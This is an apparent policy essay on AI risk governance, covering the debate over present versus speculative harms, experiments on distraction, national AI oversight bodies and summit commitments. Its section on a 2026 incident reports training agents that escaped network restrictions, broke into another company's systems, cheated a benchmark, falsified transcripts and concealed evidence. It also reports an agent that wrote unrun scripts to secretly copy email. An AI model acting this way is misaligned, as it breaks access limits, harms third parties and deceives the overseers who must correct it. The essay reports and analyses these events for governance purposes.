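Caetano and Simpson-Young denied that the risks were speculative. They pointed to the thousands of scientists who had raised the alarm, models that could help people make chemical weapons or dangerous pathogens, and early research on deception by AI systems.

A worry shared by many scientists is respectable, but their number doesn't show that it is correct. The evidence about capabilities was better, but a model's ability to describe how to make a pathogen doesn't show that a novice could follow the instructions. Caetano and Simpson-Young overstated this evidence when they wrote that existing models were "proven to be capable of helping non-experts cause a pandemic".

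Part of the disagreement comes from the word "speculative", which can apply to a mechanism or to an outcome. The mechanism here is an AI system getting round its developer's restrictions to achieve something the developer did not want, and the outcome is a resulting catastrophe. In 2023 the outcome was conjecture, and most of the evidence for the mechanism came from laboratories.

Present harms were much better documented than speculative ones. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's *Automated Decision Systems and Frontier Models* (2025), a background paper for a hearing, lists many of them. In a 2019 study, researchers found that a healthcare algorithm gave Black patients lower risk scores than white patients who were equally at risk. The algorithm had learned from past spending, and the health system had spent less on Black patients with the same conditions.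 Hundreds of American hospitals used a sepsis prediction tool that missed two-thirds of cases, according to a 2021 study. Toronto used a tool to decide when its beaches were safe, and the beaches stayed open on 64% of the days when the water was unsafe.

The paper describes the risks of frontier models as "for the moment, speculative and remote", though potentially catastrophic or even existential. The committee covered both subjects in one hearing.

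Most of the systems on the California list are fairly simple, single-purpose statistical tools. A government institute that tests frontier models for knowledge of nerve agents will never examine the sepsis tool. The letter's signatories were therefore only partly right that work on present harms prepares governments for future ones. Independent audits, incident reports and liability would help with both kinds of harm. But checking a hospital's data for racial bias would not reveal whether an AI agent (a system that takes a series of actions towards a goal with little human involvement) will stay inside its test environment.

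### The break-in at Hugging Face

Between May and July 2026, agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity training and tests got round network restrictions and communicated between runs that should have been separate. They also cheated in an evaluation, attempted to conceal the cheating, and broke into some of the computer systems at both companies, OpenAI and Hugging Face. Nobody was guiding them step by step. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 experts that the UN General Assembly set up in 2025, summarises these events in *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*.

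Social Europe's *The Hugging Face Incident and the Future of Work* describes the sequence in more detail. During training, agents found ways to communicate and reach the internet, and training reinforced this behaviour because it helped them complete their tasks. Cleaning the systems before the tests removed the communication channels but not the learned behaviour, and the agents rebuilt the channels.

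The test was ExploitGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks, 30 to 40% of which were impossible to solve as instructed. The agents worked out how the benchmark generated its answers, which would have been enough for full marks. But they acted as if a scorer would also read their working and penalise them for cheating, though no such scorer existed. They broke into Hugging Face, which stored evaluations of other agents, to find out how the supposed scorer worked, replace the test targets with altered versions, and falsify their own transcripts. Some agents ended their own runs to produce information for the rest. A minority declined to take part and called the plan unethical.

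Social Europe says around 1,200 agents took part in the attack. METR, which measures the abilities of AI systems and investigated the incident, reported that about 1,200 agents exchanged messages and about 700 of them joined the attack. According to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*, the agents compromised Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July, and OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own systems on 19 July.

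In *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, OpenAI wrote that it had first treated the intrusion mainly as a security problem. Over the following weeks, it concluded that the models, chiefly an unreleased research model, had resorted to "misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks".

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published a brief on the incident, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), on 21 September, as leaders gathered in New York. The Emirati news agency WAM (2026) reported that António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, welcomed the brief the same day, together with the leaders' call that Finland and Norway had just launched. The panel wrote that the immediate lesson was that "basic cybersecurity practices were overlooked". It was more concerned that today's training methods can produce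 agents that form their own goals, knowingly break safety rules and hide what they have done.

The two interpretations call for different remedies. Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'* quotes the brief's distinction between error and misalignment. Greater capability usually reduces errors caused by a lack of knowledge, but it may make a system that pursues the wrong goal more dangerous, because the system can plan better. Stronger network isolation would have helped in July 2026, but it may not hold against an agent that can understand the safeguards and plan around them.

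Whether this was loss of control depends on how one treats the days when nobody had noticed. The agents clearly acted against OpenAI's intentions, and OpenAI could act to stop them only once it knew. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told an audience in November 2026 that "significant loss of control events" were already happening and that OpenAI had lost control of a large part of its own computing infrastructure, Hindustan Times reported. It seems fair to call it a temporary loss of control over some computers at two companies.

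The incident largely settles whether AI systems can take unauthorised action outside a laboratory, since they did so against another company. It is much weaker evidence that such action would lead to a severe loss of control, because the agents were trying to do well in a test and people were able to stop them. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI gave no probability or date for such a loss of control, but it declined to treat that uncertainty, or the fact that this activity had stopped, as evidence that more capable agents would remain controllable.

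Some later disclosures are stronger evidence than others. On 18 November OpenAI reported that an agent had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, but had never run them. This is weaker evidence than a break-in. The company suspected the behaviour was a side effect of training models to resist malicious instructions hidden in text.

### Where present and future harms meet

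The same UN panel had published a preliminary report on 1 July, before the break-in. The panel included only findings with broad scientific consensus, according to The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026). The report still covered both present harms and control problems. The panel linked chatbots that reinforce users' existing beliefs to severe mental health incidents, "including documented deaths". The Citizen's *UN report highlights opportunities, risks and governance dilemmas of AI* quotes the report's passages on child sexual abuse material and sexual deepfakes, and its warning that "there are no scientific guarantees that AI agents will not violate instructions".

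The 2023 dispute now looks somewhat dated. Critics then mostly had narrow tools in mind, such as hiring software and facial recognition, while the summit dealt with general-purpose models. By 2026, general-purpose models were causing some of the present harm too. A government that examined a general-purpose chatbot before release could test it for dangerous flattery as well as for knowledge of pathogens.

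The panel also described an "evidence dilemma", in which proof of a danger may arrive too late to be useful. A leader who decided in 2023 to wait for a real case of agents breaking into another company would have waited until July 2026. That case was survivable, but the first clear case of another danger might not be. However, a leader who acts on every plausible warning will spend money on many dangers that never appear, while the sepsis tool keeps missing cases.

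Atoosa Kasirzadeh, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, thinks speculative risks and present harms may also be causally connected. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes decisive catastrophes, which are abrupt, large-scale events such as a takeover by a superintelligent system, from accumulative ones. In an accumulative catastrophe, many smaller disruptions weaken a society's ability to recover until another shock causes an irreversible collapse.

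Suppose that fabricated videos make voters doubt every election result, automation reduces wages and tax revenue, and frequent cyberattacks leave hospitals and banks with little spare capacity. A country could survive each of these alone. Then a financial crisis begins, and the country collapses because the government can't pay for a rescue or convince people that what it says is true. No single AI system caused the collapse, and an official looking at any one incident would not have called it existential.

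If a catastrophe might happen this way, a leader cannot sort risks into "existential" and "present" by the size of each harm. But the hypothesis is hard to test. Kasirzadeh does not try to establish where the critical thresholds lie, and societies have absorbed many overlapping shocks without collapsing. Action on present harms also should not depend on the hypothesis being right, because a woman whose partner threatens her with fabricated images needs protection whether or not deepfakes contribute to the collapse of civilisation.

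### Does worry about extinction reduce worry about bias?

The best experimental evidence on whether talk of speculative risks crowds out concern about present harms comes from *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025). Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, ran three online experiments with 10,800 people. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons that May, and another 4,800 Americans in June. Nobody took part twice, and the samples were balanced for ideology and gender.

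Hoes and Gilardi assigned participants to four groups. Three groups each read five news headlines with short introductions, one group about AI's existential risks, one about its immediate harms and one about its benefits. The control group read none. The researchers had asked ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that differences in tone would not affect the results. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how large their impact would be.

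The table shows the effect of the existential headlines on people's ratings. A positive number means the ratings rose. The P value is roughly the probability of seeing an effect at least that large if the headlines made no difference. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted it because they were testing many hypotheses. Researchers conventionally look for a value below 0.05.

| What participants rated | Study and scale | Effect of existential headlines | Adjusted P value |
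|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | Study 1, 1 to 5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | Study 3, 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | Study 3, 1 to 10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms | Study 1, 1 to 5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | Study 3, 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | Study 3, 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms | Study 2, 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
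| | Study 3, 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harms | Study 2, 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | Study 3, 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

If frightening headlines distracted people from present harms, the ratings for immediate harms should have fallen, but they fell in only one of those seven results. That result, from Study 2, narrowly misses the conventional threshold for statistical significance, so it deserves some attention, but the larger Study 3 did not reproduce it. Participants also rated AI as more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and thought the immediate harms were more likely.

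*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a commentary on the LessWrong forum, treats this as an example of a general rule that worries about AI reinforce each other. The +0.18 result in Study 1 fits that idea, but the evidence was weaker when Hoes and Gilardi repeated the test. It is safer to conclude that the headlines did not consistently reduce concern.

Reading five headlines is also very different from living through years of news coverage. A more serious limit is that the experiments measured public concern, and a person can be very worried about both bias and extinction. But a two-day summit has limited time, and a ministry with six specialists cannot assign all six full-time to both problems. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a research review, makes this point about institutional agendas, funding and regulatory attention. It contrasts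 the experiments with the work of Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can create a "visibility gap" around harms that researchers have already documented. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes herself said only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems.

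Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who work for advocacy groups and a communications agency, write that talk of extinction has not produced sustained public mobilisation. They found more promise in messages about jobs, relationships and mental health. If they are right, people who want strict rules for frontier models have a practical reason to take present harms seriously.

### Do governments have to choose?

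In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), Swoboda, Uuk and five other philosophers and policy researchers reconstruct the distraction argument from interviews and opinion pieces. According to this argument, talk of existential risk distracts from real harm today through four effects: hype and investment increase, technology executives dominate policy discussions and ask to regulate themselves, companies steer debate towards the future, and politicians write laws for systems that do not exist yet.

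They found little support for it. Investment in generative AI did rise nearly eightfold, to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT probably explains both the investment and the fear. Executives are prominent in most industries' policy debates, and those in tobacco and energy usually played down risks. In 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest models. Joe Biden's executive order on AI had covered bias, fraud and lost jobs as well as frontier models.

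Swoboda and colleagues concede that speculative risks could draw some attention away from present harms. For example, removing biased material from training data may be a priority for someone worried about discrimination but useless to someone worried about an AI takeover. They also think it is natural for an international summit to focus on global dangers, just as climate summits focus on warming rather than habitat loss. That comparison is reassuring only if leaders deal with the other problems elsewhere.

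The paper's evidence dates from 2023 and 2024, and one of its authors works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks. Newsom's veto only partly supports the paper's case. It shows that present harms can win a politician's attention, but his stated reason, that a focus on the largest models overlooked dangers from smaller, specialised ones, is very close to the distraction argument. When Donald Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, he removed its measures on discrimination along with those on frontier models.

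The leaders' declarations show a similar pattern. The New Delhi declaration omitted misuse and loss of control, but it also omitted bias, privacy and disinformation. If the two subjects competed for space, present harms should have gained when frontier risks disappeared. The autumn 2026 texts fit the critics' view better, since they brought back loss of control but not those present harms. Eight documents are too few to establish much about cause, and budgets might show a different pattern.

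In early 2025, people who worry mainly about severe risks had their own complaints about the Paris summit. Transformer objected that the draft statement ignored such risks, and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh thought the summit had neglected present harms as well.

The argument against neglecting severe risks is mainly about time. According to the transcript in Digital Watch's *From principles to practice* (2025), Chris Meserole of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, told a panel in July 2025 that some dangers might appear very quickly and on an extreme scale, when it was already too late to respond, so governments and companies would need to identify them in advance. Biased hiring software usually harms people steadily instead, so a government that acts late has failed the people already harmed but can still protect others.

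On the same panel, Udbhav Tiwari of the messaging service Signal said it was "just as important" to recognise the harm AI was already doing. His example was Recall, a Microsoft feature that regularly captures whatever is on a user's screen. Signal had to block it from capturing private messages because no existing rule had prevented Microsoft from deploying it. A prime minister could supply such a rule through ordinary privacy law, without taking anyone off preparing for a dangerous model.

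### Who sets the agenda

In 2023 the editors of *Nature* also objected to talk of an AI doomsday. They wrote that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive", a line quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to them. According to Swoboda and colleagues, the editors argued partly that such narratives encourage countries to race each other and allow a small group of executives and technologists to dominate the discussion.

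Even supporters of the Bletchley agenda accepted some of this. Caetano and Simpson-Young wrote that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had influenced the summit. They thought this desirable because those companies knew their models best, but warned that the companies might steer the summit in a way that protected their market position and avoided accountability. They proposed making liability a prominent subject, including liability for developing and releasing models as well as for using them.

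It is difficult to show that the focus on frontier AI in itself favored large developers. The forums that discussed catastrophe produced voluntary commitments, but so did the New Delhi summit, where the signatories did not discuss it. Large developers seem to get gentle treatment either way. A summit that considers only frontier models may most clearly benefit firms that were not invited, such as those selling software to rank job applicants or score tenants.

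Companies have a subtler advantage because they control much of the evidence. According to Business Standard's *Unchecked AI may pose catastrophic risks, warns UN panel preliminary report*, the UN panel found that existing safety tools often depend on limited testing data that companies disclose. The public knows about many of the incidents of 2026 because the developers reported them. A company can exaggerate a danger to make its product seem powerful, or conceal one to avoid a ban, and outsiders need access to its records to detect either.

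The best supported of the four charges is that the people harmed were absent. ARTICLE 19's *UK AI safety must start with protecting human rights at home* said the Bletchley guest list included only "a very few selected representatives from civil society". Christy Hoffman, general secretary of UNI Global Union, which represents service workers, called the exclusion of workers "shameful" and said they needed to take part from the first day. The letter's organisers held their own event in London the day before the summit. Three years later, companies still outnumbered civil society groups among the signatories of the Paris Call.

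The charge that leaders' forums neglect present harms does not depend on whether frontier risks are real. A trade unionist cannot judge whether a model could provide dangerous information about nerve agents, and doesn't need to. But a summit also decides which harms deserve leaders' attention, and people who have lost a job or a benefit because of a bad algorithm can inform that decision with knowledge that ministers and developers lack.

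Most of the countries affected have little influence. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* argues that neither an agenda focused on existential risks nor the usual list of immediate harms fits the global South well. In Kenya, for example, misinformation campaigns had done damage before today's language models existed, and the paper expects AI to make the consequences worse there than in rich countries. It does not dismiss existential risks, but questions why the fears of wealthy countries should come first.

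### What critics argue after Hugging Face

Few critics can now dismiss agents escaping their developers' restrictions as science fiction. Most remaining sceptics accept that something happened but dispute who or what was responsible. Matthias Spielkamp of AlgorithmWatch made a version of this argument in September 2026, saying that society was losing control of companies, not of technology.

The journalist Eoin Higgins comes closest to the original complaint. In *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives* (2026), he argues that OpenAI had simply failed to restrict the agents properly, and that they followed a logical path to an outside server. He thinks commentators panicked because they accepted the AI industry's own account of how powerful its products are, which they would hardly do with any other industry.

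He is right about the poor restrictions, and the UN panel agrees with him. His denial that the agents were "cheating" or "hacking" is harder to accept, because both the panel and outside investigators described attempts at concealment. An agent that only used access left open to it would have no need to falsify its transcripts. The Indian Express' *How ‘rogue’ AI agents became a ‘warning shot’ about humans losing control* reports that, according to the review by METR and Redwood Research, another research group, agents also divided up the work and shared their discoveries.

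A more careful argument, in Social Europe, is that the agents had no agency, meaning the capacity to originate their own goals, because everything they did served a task that people had given them. Responsibility would then rest with whoever set the goals and the conditions. The UN panel, by contrast, wrote that the agents had pursued a goal that developers had not assigned, which was to cheat and hide the evidence. Much of this disagreement is over how to describe the same behavior. OpenAI wanted the agents to solve the tasks, its training rewarded high scores, and the agents pursued those scores by means that OpenAI would have forbidden. Under either description, the result was still unsafe for Hugging Face, and OpenAI is not excused.

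The point about responsibility has immediate legal consequences. In *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) list inquiries by a US Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and a group of states' attorneys general, and separate ones in Alabama, California, Florida and Montana. They warn that investigators who concentrate on the model's behaviour, rather than on the environment the company designed and the decisions its managers made, risk making the company's defence for it. The phrase "the agents went rogue" makes the break-in sound like an event outside anyone's control.

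Investigators can follow that advice and still treat misalignment as real. They would ask who approved a test in which a third of the tasks were impossible, who was supposed to watch the network, and why almost a week passed between the end of the break-in and the first sign that OpenAI had noticed. They would also need to ask why training had produced agents that behaved this way. Otherwise, OpenAI could dismiss a careless manager and repair its network while other developers kept using much the same training methods.

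## What have governments done after their leaders signed?

Signing a declaration takes a leader little effort, so a signature is weak evidence of what the government will do. Better evidence is who the government put in charge afterwards, what money and legal powers that person got, and whether the signatories kept their promises to each other. By the end of 2026, Britain and Japan each had an AI committee chaired by the prime minister, and South Korea had one under its president. But the European Commission had the clearest legal power to make a company withdraw a frontier model, even though the European Union has no head of government.

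### The origin of Britain's institute

The AI Security Institute began as the Foundation Model Taskforce, before the Bletchley summit at which Sunak announced it under the name AI Safety Institute. (A foundation model is a large general-purpose model that developers can adapt to many tasks.) Sunak and his technology secretary gave the taskforce £100 million on 24 April 2023, according to the UK government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce*. They based it on the Covid-19 Vaccine Taskforce and had it report directly to them. Safety was only part of its job. The money was for computing infrastructure and for buying AI for public services, and ministers hoped that wide use of AI would raise productivity.

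The emphasis had changed by 18 June, when the investor Ian Hogarth became chair. The UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce* put safety research first and said that AI companies had already agreed, more than four months before Bletchley, to give the taskforce early or priority access to their models.

In late May, Sunak had met Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis at 10 Downing Street. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times article, traces the institute to that meeting, and Sunak recalled that the pace of development was "surprising even to them". The taskforce already had its money, so the meeting more likely changed its purpose than led to its creation.

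The institute later became part of the technology department, and so lost its direct line to the prime minister. It has otherwise done well. The Star reported that by May 2026 it had about 100 staff and had found major safety gaps in every leading model it had tested. When Anthropic decided that its Mythos model was too dangerous to release, the institute was the only government body outside the United States to get access for safety testing. It published its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model.

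But it has no regulatory power, and companies don't tell it how they train their models. The lack of training information is a serious gap after the break-in at Hugging Face, because OpenAI's agents had learned to misbehave in training. A tester who sees only the finished model has to provoke such behaviour to find it, and a model that recognises a test may behave better than usual.

Sources report the institute's funding differently. The Star reports £360 million in government backing, while Mint's *AI oversight* reports that the institute received £240 million in 2025 and has an annual budget of about £66 million. Both put the budget of the American equivalent, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, at about $10 million a year. At The Star's exchange rate, the British annual budget is nearly nine times as large, though hardly any of the leading developers are British.

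The Budget of October 2026 added £120 million for the institute, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026) lists a further £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit, which is to investigate and respond to incidents involving rogue AI agents. Such a unit could be very useful in the first hours of an emergency if its staff have the legal power to enter the data centre involved.

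### Who holds the risk in Britain

Burnham chairs the Cabinet committee, so a member of parliament can now find out who is responsible for frontier AI. The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* quotes the *Financial Times* as saying that AI had seemed "largely peripheral" to him in July, and that by December he had "pledged to take personal charge" of defending Britain against its risks.

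Responsibility is less clear below him. Kanishka Narayan attends Cabinet but is not a full member, as Ball pointed out, and Dunlop objected that his responsibilities are split between two departments. Burnham's AI Taskforce, which is unrelated to the 2023 taskforce, belongs to an office led by the cabinet secretary, Antonia Romeo, according to BCS's *All change in government departments for the tech sector*. A prime ministerial adviser on AI also supports the taskforce. If an AI agent escaped, at least four people could reasonably think that one of the others was dealing with it.

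Burnham has also taken charge of a risk that he has few legal means to reduce. In November he asked companies to be transparent. LBC's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments* reported in September that his officials had already threatened to legislate if developers did not give Britain full visibility of new models. The threat may well work on companies that sell to British customers, but he can't require that visibility until Parliament gives him the power.

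The government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill applies to organisations that suffer cyber attacks. Providers of essential services such as health, energy and water would have to report serious attacks within 24 hours, and the rules would also cover data centres, according to 10 Downing Street. The bill would not require AI models to be licensed. It also did not cover government services, so after the attack on the Department for Work and Pensions, ministers promised to review whether it should.

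In an emergency, Burnham might try using Part 2 of the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, which allows ministers to make temporary regulations and seek Parliament's approval afterwards. Ministers could perhaps use it to order a British data centre to switch off a model, but it would have no effect on a data centre in Texas. They did not use Part 2 even during the pandemic.

### AI in the national risk registers

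The UK's National Risk Register is the public version of the government's assessment of the most serious risks to the country. Emergency planners use it to decide what to prepare for. It concentrates on acute risks, such as floods and terrorist attacks. In July 2025 the government published a companion on slower problems, the *Chronic risks analysis* (2025), which covers 26 risks, including the "impacts from use and capability" of AI.

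In February 2026 an MP asked whether the next edition of the register would include scenarios in which people lose control of an AI system. In a written answer, *Artificial Intelligence: National Security*, Cabinet Office minister Dan Jarvis (2026) did not commit to including them. He replied that the 2025 edition referred to AI as a chronic risk, and that the technology department kept its own AI risk register, which included loss of control. Five months later Burnham abolished the department, and its register presumably went to the Cabinet Office with the rest of AI strategy.

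The next edition, the UK government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), came out on 14 July, six days before Burnham took office. It added seven risks, including interference in the democratic process and several cyber threats, and Defence Online (2026) linked the change to AI's effect on the number and sophistication of attacks. So emergency planners now take AI misuse into account, at least in cybersecurity.

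The label "chronic" suits some effects of AI, such as a gradual loss of jobs, but it poorly describes loss of control. Agents broke into Hugging Face over about three days. If a hospital's systems failed over a weekend, its manager would need an already rehearsed plan.

### Five arrangements compared

The table shows who was responsible for the risk in late 2026. A dash in the budget column means there is no figure to compare, not that the body has no money.

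| Place | Who is in charge | Legal power over frontier models | Known budget | Can it stop a deployment? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | Prime minister, as chair of a Cabinet committee; the AI Security Institute tests models | None specific to them; companies agree to testing | About £66 million a year for the institute, plus £120 million in the 2026 Budget | No, except perhaps through emergency regulations |
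| Japan | AI Strategic Headquarters, with the prime minister as chair and all ministers as members | Can investigate, advise and ask for cooperation; no fines | – | No |
| South Korea | National AI committee under the president; the science minister enforces the law | Can investigate breaches and order companies to end them; small fines | – | Partly, if the deployment breaches the law |
| European Union | European Commission, through its AI Office | Can demand information, evaluate models and impose large fines | – | Yes, within the EU market |
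| United States | "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton; the Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests models | Existing executive powers, such as export controls | About $10 million a year for the testing centre | Yes in practice, though not under a law on AI safety |

Japan's parliament passed its AI law in May 2025. The law set up a headquarters that brings the whole Cabinet together under the prime minister, so a dispute between ministries can reach the top of government. But the law's main purpose is to promote AI. Officials may look into cases where AI has infringed people's rights, and companies are supposed to cooperate but face no penalty if they refuse.

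South Korea's law took effect on 22 January 2026. Anyone who trains a model using more than 10^26 computing operations must assess and reduce its risks throughout its life and report the results to the science ministry. The minister can order a company to stop or correct a breach. The maximum fine for ignoring the order is 30 million won, about £16,000, and the government promised not to collect fines for at least the first year. That amount is trivial for a large developer, so the order would work mainly on companies that care about their standing in South Korea.

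The European Commission has been able to enforce the EU's AI Act against developers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can ask for documents and evaluate a model itself or through independent experts. If the evaluation raises serious concerns about a risk to the whole Union, the Commission can ask the developer to reduce the risk, or even to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A developer that refuses faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

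Chancellors and presidents approve the Commission's leadership, but none of them can order it to withdraw a model or stop it from doing so. That should reassure anyone who worries that leaders would use such a power against critics. But a recall from the European market does little about a model that a company is still training in California, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face came from training and testing.

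The American arrangement is the hardest to describe because it changes with the president's decisions. In October 2026 Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a "Super Intelligence Force", as Gizmodo reported that month. A president can create such a body without Congress, but it can use only the powers over companies that Congress has already given him or his agencies. Those powers are considerable. The export controls aimed at foreigners led Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone. It is less clear what a president could do about a dangerous model that a company offered only to Americans.

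In Britain and Japan, then, the prime minister chairs the government's AI body but has no legal power to stop a model. Burnham and Takaichi could both ask their parliaments for that power.

### The companies' promise in Seoul

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 AI companies voluntarily committed to each publish a safety framework before the Paris summit of February 2025. Four more companies joined later. Each framework had to state the capability thresholds at which the company would consider a risk intolerable and what it would do as a model approached them. A company was not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below the threshold.

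In December 2025, ten months after the deadline, METR's list of these frameworks covered twelve companies, or 60% of the 20. Mistral AI, which later signed the Paris Call, was not among the twelve.

The dates suggest that the promise had some effect. Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI all published their frameworks in the first ten days of February 2025, just before or as leaders arrived in Paris, although xAI's was only a draft. It's hard to think of another reason for four competitors to publish in the same week or so. But Anthropic and OpenAI had published frameworks in 2023, and Google DeepMind published its own four days before the Seoul pledge. Leaders can't take much credit for those three, though Google may have timed its publication for the summit.

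Publishing a framework is also easier than writing a good one. SaferAI, a French non-profit, assessed the twelve frameworks in *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), using 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that copied its competitors' best practice on every criterion would still have scored only 52%. The criteria are demanding, and a young industry would probably do badly on them even if it tried hard, but it is difficult to excuse a score of 8% on those grounds.

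Nobody was responsible for enforcing the pledge. In August 2025, some 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking it by making Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March and publishing safety information only weeks later. Google replied that it was honouring its commitments, and the parliamentarians could do nothing more except pass a law.

Olson's *Paris AI summit's pinky promises aren't enough to keep us safe* reported in February 2025 that the physicist and campaigner Max Tegmark had complained that the summit should have turned such promises into requirements. Legislators elsewhere have partly done this. Since January 2026, a Californian law has required the largest developers to publish and follow a safety framework, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation, and the EU's code of practice for its AI Act contains a similar provision. The Seoul summit gave legislators a model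 to copy, but legislators might have found one without it, since several companies already had frameworks.

### The institutes and the science report

The leaders in Seoul also agreed to link their AI institutes. The network began work in San Francisco in November 2024 with nine countries and the European Union as members. In their first joint exercise, the members tested Llama 3.1 after Meta had released it, too late to influence the release. They did learn a good deal about why two laboratories get different results from the same model.

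The members have since dropped "safety" from the network's name. It is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and the signatories of the Paris Call want to use its work for a common evaluation framework, ABC Color reported.

Some of its members can contribute much less than others. France created its institute around the time of the Paris summit by combining existing bodies, and Europe 1's *Sommet de l'IA* noted that the government mentioned no public funding for it. Access is also unequal. Anthropic, for example, chose only one foreign tester for Mythos. An institute without access depends on what Britain or the United States will share, and the British institute keeps much of its research private.

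Governments have kept their promise of a science report more fully than any other. The countries at Bletchley asked Yoshua Bengio to lead a review of the evidence on advanced AI. An interim version appeared before the Seoul summit, the first full edition in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. More than 30 nations supported the second edition, according to Security Management's *New International AI Safety Report Spotlights Emerging Risks* (2026). That edition covers deepfakes as well as biological weapons and cyberattacks.

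Leaders have been slower to use it. The first edition came out less than two weeks before the Paris summit. According to Olson, Tegmark complained that the summit should at least have addressed the report's warnings.

### How the G7's promises are scored

The G7 Research Group at the University of Toronto checks whether the G7's members do what their leaders promise. Its researchers pick a sample of commitments from each summit and follow them until shortly before the next. A member gets +1 for full compliance, 0 for partial compliance or work in progress, and −1 for doing nothing or the opposite. The group then averages the scores and can turn the average into a percentage:

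compliance = 50 × (average score + 1)

Suppose five of the eight members (the seven countries and the EU) comply fully with a promise on AI, two comply partly and one does nothing. The average is (5 − 1) / 8 = 0.5, which gives 75%.

That high mark has three limitations. First, the researchers check whether a government's actions match its promise, not whether the summit caused them, so a government gets full credit for a law it was going to pass anyway. Second, vague promises are easier to keep. A government that has promised to "deepen cooperation" on AI can comply by holding a workshop, while one that has promised to test every frontier model before release may do a lot of valuable work and still get a 0. Third, an average doesn't show which governments failed. If the United States is the one member that does nothing, compliance can be 75% without affecting most frontier developers.

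Leaders can also drop a subject without breaking a promise about it. In 2023 the G7 launched the Hiroshima process, which produced a voluntary code of conduct for developers and, later, a system for companies to report on how they follow it. In *The G7 Summit Missed an Opportunity for Progress on Global AI Governance*, Shamir and Khullar (2025) found that the governance of leading models was mostly absent from the 2025 summit in Canada. The leaders' statement was about prosperity, and its main initiatives were to speed up the use of AI in government and small firms, so a government could comply with it fully and do nothing about loss of control.

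### The Paris Call and its critics

The signatories of the Paris Call promised several things that an outsider could check. They agreed to collect non-sensitive test results in a public repository, in a standard format, which would let people compare different companies' models. They also promised better early warning of serious incidents and said they would study a dedicated mechanism for international cooperation, according to ABC Color. But the French presidency announced no timetable or sanctions (Libnanews, 2026), so outsiders have no deadline for judging whether the repository is late.

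A day after the meeting, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA) said the Paris Call was too weak. The article also noted that the text sets no shared risk limits. A developer can therefore disclose that its model is dangerous and still release it without breaking any promise in the Call. CeSIA had helped organise an appeal in September 2025 for governments to agree on such limits, or "red lines", for AI by the end of 2026.

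Canadian critics made the same complaint about enforcement. Florian Martin-Bariteau, who directs a centre for law and technology at the University of Ottawa, did not object to the declaration's contents, but said that without regulators to follow up, "it will never work. Because it hasn't worked before." Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without 'teeth,' what can it do?*, which quotes him, also reports that Mark Carney had just announced a $1.6 billion public investment in Cohere, one of the companies that signed. That investment gives the government a reason to be patient with Cohere. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* likewise says it is unclear how anyone would enforce the commitments, or how much they could achieve without the American and Chinese governments.

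Macron has not answered CeSIA directly, as far as is publicly known, but he had given a partial defence in an interview with *Les Echos* on the day of the meeting. He said the participants were creating "the beginning" of frontier AI regulation, and that France would promote European rules and push the Americans, Canadians and others to follow, according to Journal du Net's *Emmanuel Macron appelle à interdire l'IA présentant un risque pour les enfants* (2026). He was talking mostly about protecting children, and said companies would accept the principle of audits before children could use their models.

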